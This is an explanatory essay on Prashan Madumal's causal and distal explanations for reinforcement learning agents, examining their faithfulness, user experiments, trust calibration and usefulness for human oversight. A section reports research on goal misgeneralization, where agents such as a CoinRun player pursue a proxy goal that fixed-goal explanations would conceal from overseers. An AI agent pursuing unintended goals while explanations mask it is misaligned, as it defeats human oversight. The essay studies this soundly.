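# What Prashan Madumal's causal explanations offer for trust and oversight of AI agents

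## How the causal explanations are made and what they were meant to achieve

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of computer science aimed at making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Prashan Madumal worked in this field as a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, alongside Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg and Frank Vetere. He later became a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, working on trustworthy AI and explainability.

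The Melbourne group, led by Miller, started from the needs of the listener. The group argued on its University of Melbourne project page, *Explainable artificial intelligence*, that people need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to judge whether those decisions are correct and fair, and that describing the software's internal processes is not enough for this. Madumal applied this approach to reinforcement learning, where researchers had hardly explored explanation, as he noted in *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020). He wanted agents that could answer two questions from an onlooker: "why did you do that?" and "why didn't you do this other thing?"

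### Agents that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually describe its situation as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. T gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, and R gives the reward for taking an action in a state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. During training, the agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

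Madumal's agents were "model-free", meaning they learned a policy without learning T or R. They are hard to explain because such a policy links states to actions but contains no explicit account of what an action will lead to. The policy is even less help with a "why not?" question, which concerns events that never happened. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) concluded that the policy alone could not supply the answers and proposed using a causal model alongside it. That paper was a preprint; Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) published the final version under the same title at AAAI, a large general AI conference.

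### The case for causes

Madumal chose a causal model on the premise, taken from cognitive science, that people carry rough models of what causes what and use them to act, to make sense of new events and to explain those events to others. People also reason with counterfactuals, events that did not happen but could have. *Explainable Agency in Intelligent Agents* (Madumal, 2019) connected this to the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A reasoner on the lowest rung knows only which things go together. A reasoner on the second rung can work out what an intervention would do. Explaining why one event occurred instead of another requires the top rung, counterfactuals. Madumal also cited earlier research which found that users of intelligent systems most wanted to ask "why" and "why not".

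From this he hypothesised that an explanation modelled on the human pattern is more likely to be intuitive, because it should be easier for a machine to imitate human explanation than for people to get used to an unfamiliar kind. The hypothesis seems reasonable, but it is about how easily people take in causal explanations, not whether the causes given are the ones that produced the agent's choice. People could take in a fluent explanation just as easily if it gave the wrong causes.

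### The action influence model

The formal tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables and equations. Each internal variable has one equation, which gives its value in terms of its causes. External variables have none, because their values are set outside the model. The group's follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. Whether the user has coffee is an internal variable that depends on whether the robot has coffee and where the robot is, while rain is external. If the user has coffee, the actual cause is that the robot had coffee and was in the right place, since the user would have none if either fact were different. In this framework, an explanation consists of the causes the listener does not already know.

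Madumal's action influence model adapts the structural causal model by tying every causal arrow to an action of the agent. An ordinary structural causal model has one equation for each internal variable, while an action influence model has a separate equation for each action, or set of actions, that affects the variable. Variables with no outgoing arrows are the reward variables, which represent the agent's goals.

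The main demonstration used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, put up buildings, train an army and attack. The method has three phases.

A person first draws the causal graph. The graph for StarCraft II has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and allied units, and two reward variables, the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed. The arrows are labelled with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit, and attack. For example, arrows labelled "train an offensive unit" run from supply depots and from barracks to allied units, because depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains soldiers. The agent does not discover any of this structure, and Madumal and colleagues named the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness.

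Next, while the agent trains, the system records the agent's experience and fits a regression for each equation in the graph. The equation for allied units under "train an offensive unit", for instance, estimates how many units to expect from the current counts of depots and barracks. The preprint describes feeding in the data in batches of 5,000 steps. For StarCraft II the regressions were linear, which is a strong assumption, though Madumal and his colleagues suggested decision trees or Bayesian methods for domains where it fails. They did not try to learn the full dynamics of the game, because they reasoned that with the arrows already in place, approximate equations would be enough to explain single decisions. They put usefulness to the listener ahead of accuracy, writing that the equations "can be wrong but still useful for the explainee".

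In the last phase, the system generates an explanation from the graph. It sets the variables to their values in the current state of the game, finds the arrows labelled with the action being explained, and follows the chain from there to the reward.

### From a causal chain to an answer

Madumal and colleagues call the whole chain, with the current value of every variable on it, a complete explanation. In a large graph, this would overwhelm the listener, so they defined a *minimally complete explanation*. It keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables at the end of the chain, and the variables that directly affect the reward.

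Psychological research by John McClure and Denis Hilton suggested that people put goals first when they explain actions. A reward is the nearest thing an agent has to a goal, but a reward figure means little to a person, so Madumal's explanations use the reward's immediate causes in place of a goal. These causes alone would give only a long-term motive, so the explanations also include the variable that the action directly affects, which gives the short-term motive. For the question "why build a supply depot?", the number of depots is the immediate reason, the number of allied units is the last step before the reward, and the destroyed units and buildings are the reward. The explanation omits barracks, which also lie on this chain.

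An action can start more than one chain. The preprint's rule for choosing among them was to add up how far the current values of each chain's variables were from their optimal values, and to present the chain with the largest total. The rule was based on the idea that the most surprising fact best resolves the listener's puzzlement.

The system answers a "why not?" question with a *contrastive explanation*, which gives the reason the agent took one action rather than another. It needs the equations for this because it has to estimate a situation that did not occur. It works out the conditions under which the other action would have been the best choice. To do so, it fixes the variables that come before that action at their current values and uses the equations to simulate what follows. It then compares the chain for the actual action with the chain for the alternative and keeps only the variables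 whose values differ.

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and an onlooker asks why it did not build barracks. The game currently has one supply depot, but there would be three in the counterfactual state where building barracks is the best choice. The answer is built around this difference, which a sentence template puts into English: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, in order to have more supply depots, as the goal is to have more destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

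That sentence tells the onlooker that the agent is trying to get more depots, but not that it has one or that having three would change its choice, although the system has just calculated both numbers. Someone trying to predict the agent's next move would probably want the second number most. The group's templates varied in whether they included numbers. An example in the 2019 preprint, where the agent trains marines instead of building barracks, tells the listener that there are two barracks and that two is optimal. The template in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* states that the number of allied units is below the optimal 18. It also adds the later action that the present one makes possible, in this case an attack enabled by training marines.

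### More trust, or better-placed trust

Madumal and his co-authors described two benefits of explanations for trust that are easily confused. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) treats explanation as a conversation in which the listener can ask follow-up questions and dispute what the explainer has said. In the introduction, they write that an appropriate explanation can promote trust and so improve cooperation between people and AI. They add in the next sentence that explanations help people reason about "the extent to which, if at all, they should trust" whoever provides them. Madumal repeats both sentences in his doctoral summary of the same year.

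Of the promised benefits, only greater trust appears in the causal paper's hypotheses. One hypothesis was that causal explanations give people a better mental model of the agent, and with it a better understanding of its strategies. The other was that better understanding "promotes trust in the agent".

For a good agent, the two aims coincide. But if an agent plays badly and an explanation makes this clear, a person who follows the explanation will trust the agent less. That outcome is a failure by the causal paper's hypothesis and a success by the dialogue paper's standard. Madumal and his co-authors came close to making this point when trust ratings did not rise significantly in their experiment. One reason they offered was that the agent was perhaps "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

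The dialogue paper's second sentence describes *calibrated trust*, which is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. Soon afterwards, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020), which Miller co-wrote, helped make the idea precise by separating trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. In this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust also depends on the user being able to anticipate the impact of the system's decisions, so an explanation that helps people predict an agent helps meet one condition for trust but does not establish how much trust the agent deserves.

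Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, then applied the distinction to how the field measures trust. Most studies ask participants to rate their trust and count an increase as a success. Miller objected that an increase is uninformative unless the researchers know how trustworthy the system is, and that a good explanation should lower trust in a system that is worse than people first believed. A proper test would therefore vary the quality of the system and check whether trust changes with it. He also distinguished perceived trust, which people report on a questionnaire, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on the system when they have something to lose.

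This is still the standard. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) also hold that higher trust is not desirable in itself, and that users' trust should match what the system can do under the conditions they meet. Their experiment suggests that this is hard to achieve. They showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, each with the same kinds of explanatory cues, and participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the series.

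### What an overseer needs

Calibrated trust matters most when the person watching the agent is expected to intervene. *Oversight* here means a person's ability to notice, judge and correct what an agent does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Miller and Sonenberg co-wrote, describes oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. To intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. The paper says only that explainability, along with other kinds of transparency, "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight.

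Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer has the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Explanations can help with the knowledge, but they don't help an overseer whose stop button does not work or whose attention has wandered after hours of uneventful watching. Sterz and colleagues also expect the overseer to know much more than the reason for a single action, including the risks, the available interventions and their likely effects.

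Madumal's explanations describe what an action is good for. Their wording may be awkward for an overseer, because the template presents whatever the agent did as the "more desirable" action and attaches a goal to it, so a mistaken move would be justified in the same way. The follow-up paper acknowledges that the equations describe the environment and not the policy, so the answers give reasons why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. That may be enough for a player who wants to follow the game, but an overseer looking for the moment when the agent goes wrong also needs *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the choice.

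## Do the explanations describe the agent? Computational tests, hand-drawn graphs and scale

Madumal and colleagues checked their causal models against running agents by *task prediction*, in which a person or a model predicts the agent's next action. They reasoned that a model too inaccurate to pass would be of no use to a human listener. The test only indirectly measures whether the models are faithful to the agent. Its stated purpose was to check whether they were "faithful to the problem", meaning the game or control task, and a model can describe a game well without describing how a particular player chooses its moves.

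### Predicting the next action from the causal model

The prediction procedure runs every fitted equation on the current state. Each equation belongs to one action and predicts the value of one variable. The procedure finds the equation whose prediction differs most from the actual value and predicts that the agent will take that equation's action next. Suppose the equation for allied units under "train an offensive unit" gives a far larger army than the agent has, while the other equations give values close to the present ones. The procedure predicts that the agent will train soldiers.

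The justification is that the agent will try to follow the optimal policy, and so will take the action that does most to correct the current situation. Madumal and colleagues described this as an approximation. The rule in effect predicts what a good player would do, so it works only as long as the agent plays well. The published rule also compares raw differences, so it could select a variable just because its values are large.

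The test covered six domains, each with an agent trained by a different algorithm. With linear regression, the procedure identified the right action 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 83.8% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It scored between 68% and 70% in three other standard benchmarks. It scored 56.9% in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot whose continuous actions the model could not handle accurately. Neural networks raised the LunarLander score from 68.4% to 72.1%, but in most domains they were only slightly more accurate than linear regression and took longer to train.

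The best of these scores, 94.7% on StarCraft II, calls for some caution. The task was a cut-down version of the game with nine variables and four actions, and Madumal and colleagues noted that scores were highest in domains with a clear causal structure. They also gave no score for a predictor that always names the agent's most common action, so it is hard to tell how much of the 94.7% is due to the causal equations.

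Even a perfect score would not show why the agent chose an action, since the equations describe the environment and not the policy. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) builds a causal model of the choice itself, for agents that plan. Its variables are the transition probabilities, the rewards and the values of states, and its equations are the ones a planner solves to get its policy. For problems with a fixed number of steps, the paper proves that the resulting graph preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in the reasoning that selects the action. The proof depends on the planner's calculation being explicit. A model-free agent has no such calculation to copy, so the Melbourne group modelled its policy by imitating the agent's choices.

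### A decision tree that copies the agent

The distal model, from the group's follow-up paper *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, takes its reasons from a *surrogate policy*, a simple model trained to copy the agent's choices. The surrogate is a decision tree, which checks a state against a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as "more than two barracks", to reach an action. The system saves the state and action at every step of the agent's training and fits the tree to random batches of these pairs. A large tree would give the listener too many conditions, so the group capped the number of leaves (end points) at the number of actions, intending one leaf for each action.

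To explain an action, the system collects the conditions on the path to that action's leaf. It then looks up the action's causal chain in the hand-drawn graph, discards any condition whose variable is not on the chain, and adds the reward variables at the end.

"Why not?" questions need one more step. Suppose the agent has built a supply depot and an onlooker asks why it did not build barracks. The decision tree's path to "build a supply depot" requires that the agent have at most five allied units and more than two barracks, and it has three barracks. The system starts with the condition nearest the leaf, which is the one on barracks. It lowers the boundary value of two by 0.01 and replaces the actual three barracks with the resulting 1.99. With that change, the tree gives "build barracks". The number of barracks is also on the causal chain for that action, so the answer contrasts three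 barracks with 1.99 and names destroyed units and buildings as the goal.

This is more useful to someone trying to predict the agent than the earlier model's statement that more depots are desirable, because it gives a threshold at which the choice would change. The number is clumsy, because nobody can own 1.99 barracks, and since the condition was "more than two", exactly two would have been enough. The threshold also comes from the tree, and the paper does not report testing whether the agent itself would switch at that point.

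The later action in a distal explanation comes from a third component, a small recurrent neural network, which processes sequences. It learns from traces of past states and actions that end in one of the last actions of a causal chain, and it predicts the next action and the expected reward. The system mentions the predicted action only if it also lies on the causal chain of the current one. When an explanation states that training marines will "enable" an attack, the claim of enablement comes mainly from the hand-drawn graph, because the network learned which actions tend to follow others. The computational evaluation scored the tree but not this network.

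The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the structural equations in every domain.

| Domain | State variables / actions | Structural equations, best of three regressions | Surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
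| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

### What a match with the agent can support

Researchers still measure surrogates in this way. *ReShap* (2026), a recent method for explaining reinforcement learning agents, defines fidelity as the share of states in which the interpretable policy and the original one choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π_surrogate(s) = π_agent(s)]

The term in the sum is 1 when the two actions agree and 0 when they do not.

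On LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the tree scored 72.8%, so it predicted the wrong action in more than a quarter of cases. In those cases the state does not satisfy the conditions on the tree's path to the action the agent took, so the system cannot give a valid reason for that action, even from its own tree. A surrogate like this can support a rough account of what the agent usually responds to, but it cannot reliably show why the agent made a particular decision. The problem is worse for an overseer, who most needs an explanation when the agent does something unusual, because a tree fitted to the bulk of the agent's behaviour is probably least reliable in those cases.

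Removing the cap on the number of the tree's leaves raised the LunarLander score only to 72.9% and lowered the StarCraft II score from 97.4% to 86.0%. The data may be partly to blame. The system collects examples throughout training and draws on them uniformly, so the agent's poor early choices count as much as its later, better ones.

A tree can closely match an agent's choices and still give a false explanation of them. The CartPole agent's tree had two leaves, so a single threshold on one variable matched 96.8% of the agent's choices, and every explanation would cite that variable. The agent may rely on that variable, or on another that moves together with it. If army size and elapsed time always rise together, a tree that splits on time will match an agent that responds to army size, but an explanation based on that split will be false. Outside reinforcement learning, Eshbaugh (2025),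 in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple surrogates closely matched the outputs of neural networks trained to predict quantities, yet failed to recover what made the networks better than simpler models. In several cases the surrogate predicted the data worse than a plain linear model did.

### The goal in every explanation

Both of Madumal's models end their explanations with a goal, which comes from reward variables that the designer draws into the graph. The system reaches these variables by following the arrows from the action it is explaining, and nothing the agent does can change which variables they are. The definitions therefore imply, although this inference appears in neither paper, that if an agent had learned to pursue some other goal, explanations of its actions would still name the intended one.

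Agents sometimes learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It had kept its skills but was using them to pursue a different goal. The researchers needed further experiments to identify that goal, because the behaviour fitted both "move right" and "move to the wall at the end".

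Suppose a designer had drawn an action influence graph for CoinRun with the coin as the reward variable. If someone asked why the agent jumped over an obstacle, the system would answer that the goal was to get the coin. It would give the same answer during training, when nobody could tell the two goals apart, and while the agent ran straight past the coin.

The surrogate tree could in principle expose the problem, since a tree that copies an agent that ignores the coin should make little use of the coin's position. But the causal filter removes conditions on variables that the designer did not place on the route to the reward, and an unintended goal may well show up in those conditions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a tree as the agent's policy instead of training a tree to copy it. In one case study, the readable tree is used to detect a wrongly learned goal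 in a grid world where the target had always been in the top right corner during training.

Better training has not eliminated this failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that domain randomization, the standard practice of varying the training environment, still produced agents that followed a proxy for the intended goal. In the same paper, methods based on regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) were more robust. An overseer therefore has a practical reason to want the agent's goal treated as an open question, but Madumal's graphs fix the goal in advance.

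### Drawing the graph by hand

The designer has to supply the rest of the graph as well as the goal nodes. Madumal and colleagues defended drawing it by hand, arguing that it is much easier to state which variables influence which than to learn the full dynamics of an environment, and that the assumptions can be tested on data. This seems right for nine variables. A designer can fit an equation along each arrow and see whether it predicts anything. The check is weaker for whatever the designer left out, because a variable missing from the graph has no equation to test.

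The defence also weakens as the number of variables grows. Nine variables allow 72 possible arrows, before anyone labels them with actions, and a hundred allow 9,900. The group drew the graphs for its StarCraft II scenarios and the five other benchmarks by hand, and conceded in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that this "may become infeasible in larger domains". The group treated producing a graph and explaining with one as separate problems, and proposed steering agents' exploration during training so that they discover causal structure. Other researchers took up the problem of producing graphs, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also names as the work's shortcoming.

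### Learning the graph from data

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removed two of Madumal's restrictions. Its method learns the graph from the agent's experience and allows continuous actions, such as setting an engine's throttle anywhere between two limits.

The method begins with statistical tests of conditional independence. For each pair of variables, it tests whether the present value of one helps predict the next value of the other, given all the other variables and actions. If it does, the method draws an arrow. A neural network then learns the equation for each variable, with weights that show how strongly each cause matters under a given action. Dropping the causes with low weights leaves an action influence model for that action. To explain a decision, the method simulates several steps ahead with the agent's policy and traces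 the paths from the action to the rewards.

Yu and colleagues tested this in an environment they designed to contain misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the true causal dependencies, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using the network weights with no causal graph. The model was also accurate enough to train agents on. In four tasks, agents trained with it performed nearly as well as agents trained with ordinary dense networks, which are more accurate in principle but not useful for explanation.

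Yu and colleagues argued that training and explaining with the same model makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. The argument has some merit, since the model then shapes what the agent learns. But the policy is still a separate network, and the causal chains describe the consequences of an action. The argument also does not apply to their lunar lander example, where they fitted the model to 150,000 samples from an agent that had already finished training.

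Missing arrows in the learned graphs are informative but ambiguous. In a StarCraft II task about building marines, the method found no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers gather the money. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the agent not having explored building more workers enough. So the graph was wrong about the game but showed a gap in the agent's experience that an overseer might want to know about. In the lunar lander task, the method found no cause for the lander coming to rest, and Yu and colleagues concluded that rest was not important to the agent's policy. An equally possible explanation, which they also suggested, is that the data contained too few examples to reveal the connection.

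The method still had difficulty with scale. The game's interface supplies hundreds of variables for the marine task, too many for the method, so Yu and colleagues reduced them to six. They considered it a weakness that the method requires knowing how the environment divides into variables.

In *CausalXRL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) sought to reduce the computation needed for independence tests, which rises steeply as variables gain more neighbours in the graph. For each pair of variables, their method fits a sum of many small regression trees to estimate how much a change in one variable alters the other when the remaining variables are held fixed. This model produces a range of estimates, and the method draws an arrow if the central 95% of them fall on the same side of zero. On a task with 14 variables, this took half a second,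 compared with 20.9 and 7.4 seconds for two established methods based on independence tests.

Zhang and colleagues also stopped tying the arrows to actions. In a strategy game where many units act at once, an arrow labelled "attack" from attacking units to the enemy base shows only what is already obvious on the screen. They wanted arrows between strategic quantities, such as the numbers of each kind of unit on either side.

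Zhang and colleagues checked the result against the agent by predicting its actions from the variables that the graph identified as causes of the action. Accuracy was 91.4% on CartPole with four variables, 88.7% on LunarLander with eight, 90.2% on a two-player version of Pong with twelve, and 86.0% on a small strategy game with fourteen. An ordinary decision tree did better on CartPole, at 94.1%, and worse on the other three, with 80.3% on the strategy game. The LunarLander figure is not comparable with Madumal's 72.8%, because they kept only the test cases in which the graph contained causes for the action and did not run Madumal's model as a baseline.

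The method still needs experts to choose the variables, and its causal estimates are valid only if no relevant variable is left out. Some arrows also depend on the threshold. Raising it from 90% to 95% removes the arrow from the enemy's barracks to its heavy units, although barracks produce heavy units in this game. Raising it from 95% to 99% removes both arrows of a trade-off between two types of unit that is central to one of the worked examples. Zhang and colleagues advise treating such arrows as weaker evidence, and they expect graphs with hundreds of variables to remain difficult.

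They are more explicit about faithfulness than Madumal's group was, describing the learned graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, meant to match what the agent does "rather than to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations". One way to close the gap between the graph and the agent's reasoning is to use the graph in choosing the agent's actions. *CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) does this by using a learned graph to re-weight the actions proposed by a language model.

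Another approach is to look inside the agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) located what appeared to be plans in a model-free agent's internal state, then altered that state. The agent then formed and carried out the worse plans written into its internal state, which is evidence that the plans helped produce its behaviour. Neither of Madumal's computational tests intervened on the agent in this way.

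## What experiments with people found about understanding, trust and dialogue

An explanation can help someone predict an agent even if it misstates the agent's reasons, so testing whether explanations are faithful cannot show whether they help people. Madumal's group tested its explanations on people twice, first with the action influence model and then with the distal model, and tested its dialogue protocol in a separate experiment.

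### Predicting the agent's next move

For the first experiment, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 30 to each of four groups. Everyone watched clips from one 22-minute recording of the agent playing StarCraft II against the game's built-in opponent. One group got no explanations. Another got "relevant-variable" explanations, based on an older method, which state only that an action is likely to increase a given variable. The third group got standard causal explanations, and the fourth got more detailed ones that added the game's basic actions to the graph.

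Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips, and those in the explanation groups could pick "why" and "why not" questions from a menu and read the answers beside a diagram. In the test, they watched eight new clips and, after each, predicted what the agent would do next. Four clips followed causal chains they had already seen, and four required them to combine chains. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, for a maximum of 16.

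| Explanation | Mean score | p-value against no explanation | p-value against relevant-variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | 0.930 | – |
| None | 8.53 | – | – |

These p-values come from the paper's table. The body text swaps 0.006 and 0.034, but the table must be right, since there the larger difference has the smaller p-value.

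The standard causal explanations helped modestly. People who received them got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people who received none. The more detailed version did not differ significantly from any other condition.

Participants hardly ever answered "I don't know", even though the group without explanations was wrong almost half the time. When Madumal and colleagues rescored the test with no points for that answer, the group means fell by at most 0.1, which implies fewer than ten such answers in 960 predictions.

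### Adding the later action

Before building the distal model, the researchers studied how people explain an agent's behaviour. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that 30 people watched StarCraft II agents, a third of them with causal explanations, a third with relevant-variable explanations and a third with none. Each person then wrote eight explanations of new clips, and the researchers labelled the concepts in all 240 explanations. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features such as the number of supply depots. Future actions were the third most common concept. For example, one person wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

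This finding led the group to include a later action in its explanations. The finding may be partly due to the procedure, because participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action.

The group then tested the distal model on 90 people in three tasks. The adversarial task was the usual game of building a base and attacking the enemy. In the rescue task, the agent had to find a missing unit and fly it home. In the collaborative task, the agent and the participant each controlled part of a map and had to put up a series of buildings that led to an "elite" unit. Every participant did all three tasks, each with a different type of explanation, so 30 people tried each combination. They answered four questions per task, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives these proportions of correct answers:

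| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three tasks, but they clearly beat causal explanations only in the collaborative one (p < 0.001), where participants had to say what they themselves would do next instead of what the agent would do. A distal explanation names the action that the current action makes possible, which is probably what a partner needs to know. The group's largest effect is therefore evidence about working with an agent, and only indirectly about predicting what it will do.

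The original causal explanations beat no explanation only in the adversarial task, and whether that difference is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the test. The paper's test of proportions gives a chi-squared statistic of 5.437 and p = 0.019. That statistic comes from comparing 64 correct answers out of 120 with 46 out of 120, which treats four answers from each of 30 people as 120 independent observations. But a person who has worked out how the agent plays will tend to get several answers right. If one person's answers have a correlation of ρ with each other, 120 answers carry only as much information as 120/(1 + 3ρ) independent ones, and the statistic must be divided by 1 + 3ρ. A correlation of 0.14 would raise the p-value above 0.05. The paper also reports a t-test on participants' scores, which avoids this problem and gives p = 0.056.

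The first experiment found the same gap of 15 percentage points in nearly the same game, with about 68% of predictions correct against 53%. Together, the two experiments still make it likely that causal explanations help people predict an agent in this game. There is less evidence that they help in other tasks, since the gaps were nine points in the rescue task and four in the collaborative one, and neither was significant.

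Predicting an agent's next action is also a narrow test of understanding. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cite Madumal's experiment as an example of this test. They note that the answer can be easy to guess, and that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who can predict single actions may still not understand the agent's goal.

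### Whether people know that they have understood

Participants in the first StarCraft II experiment also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. Causal explanations scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than relevant-variable ones for completeness, detail and satisfaction. For understanding, the difference was only 0.4 points and not significant (p = 0.316). The causal group predicted the agent better than the relevant-variable group did, but did not clearly report understanding it better.

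The opposite mismatch, where people feel they understand an agent but don't, would be more dangerous for an overseer. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found this mismatch in an experiment with 100 people, reported in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals, one of which was to lose lives as fast as possible. Participants saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had.

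Guessing would get 25% of answers right. The best method, which showed a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, reached 53.0%, and the other three reached 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5%. How well participants said they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, and they were often overconfident. With the method that described the agent's next action in words, answers that people were "very confident" in were right only 20.8% of the time.

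Towers and colleagues did not test Madumal's explanations, and their goal test would not suit these explanations because they state the goal outright. But the results are a good reason to give little weight to satisfaction ratings, including those in Madumal's experiments.

### Finding the cause of a failure

An overseer has to recognise when an agent is going wrong and understand why. Madumal's experiments did not test this, but Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025). They trained agents to make coffee in a simple virtual world, using odd recipes (lava could be an ingredient) so that common sense would help little. The agents were deliberately brittle. They had trained on a fixed layout, and they failed or wasted effort when the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object.

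All 70 participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. A model of the environment that ran backwards and had trained alongside the agent produced these images. Participants then chose the object responsible from one list and what had happened to it from another, with a one in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

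People with the extra images found the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those without them. The improvement was also significant within each of the four scenarios. Each person answered only once per scenario, so this result does not depend on treating repeated answers from the same person as independent. In the hardest case, an object that the recipe did not need was removed, and 27% of people found the cause with the images, compared with 3% without.

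This is stronger evidence of usefulness for oversight than any of Madumal's results, but it supports a different kind of explanation, in which images show what the agent was missing. Madumal's templates justify whatever the agent did, and it is unclear whether they would help anyone notice a mistake.

*CausalXRL*, which learns its causal graphs from data, is closer to Madumal's approach. Zhang and colleagues tested it with eight experienced strategy-game players, who answered questions such as how the agent would counter an enemy building heavy units. Each player answered some questions with a causal graph and different ones without it. Without the graph, they could consult earlier states and estimates of how much each feature had contributed to the agent's decision.

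The experts got 8 of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 of 8 without it. That is encouraging, but with so few answers Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.08, and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The experts could also look at the graph while answering, whereas Madumal's participants had to apply what they remembered from earlier clips.

### What the trust questions measured

Of the group's experiments, only the first one with StarCraft II measured trust. At the end, participants rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. None of the four ratings differed significantly between the groups of participants. The abstract nevertheless lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations "perform better", while the introduction and results section correctly report no significant effect on trust.

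The questions came from a scale that Robert Hoffman and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), and they suit a tool that gives answers. As reprinted in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), the reliability item includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time". The safety item is about whether relying on the tool will lead to the right answers. People watching a recorded game get no answers from the agent and do not rely on it for anything.

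Even with better wording, the experiment could not have tested calibrated trust, because everyone watched the same agent, with one fixed level of ability. As Miller's objection implies, a rise in trust would have meant little without knowing how good the agent was, and the lack of a significant change is just as hard to interpret.

With a better and a worse agent, the test is a simple comparison. If T is the average trust in an agent, explanations improve calibration when they widen the gap in trust between the good agent and the bad one:

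(T_good − T_bad) with explanations > (T_good − T_bad) without explanations

The StarCraft II experiment measured trust in one agent with and without explanations, so it could not estimate either side of this comparison.

Miller described experiments in which participants would have to depend on an agent. Researchers can make a weaker agent by adding noise to a good one, then let participants get to know both with the help of explanations. Participants then choose which agent should perform each of a series of tasks, without seeing its answers first. The stakes can be small, such as a bonus or points in a game. In the first StarCraft II experiment, by contrast, everyone received $8.50 and nobody had to depend on the agent.

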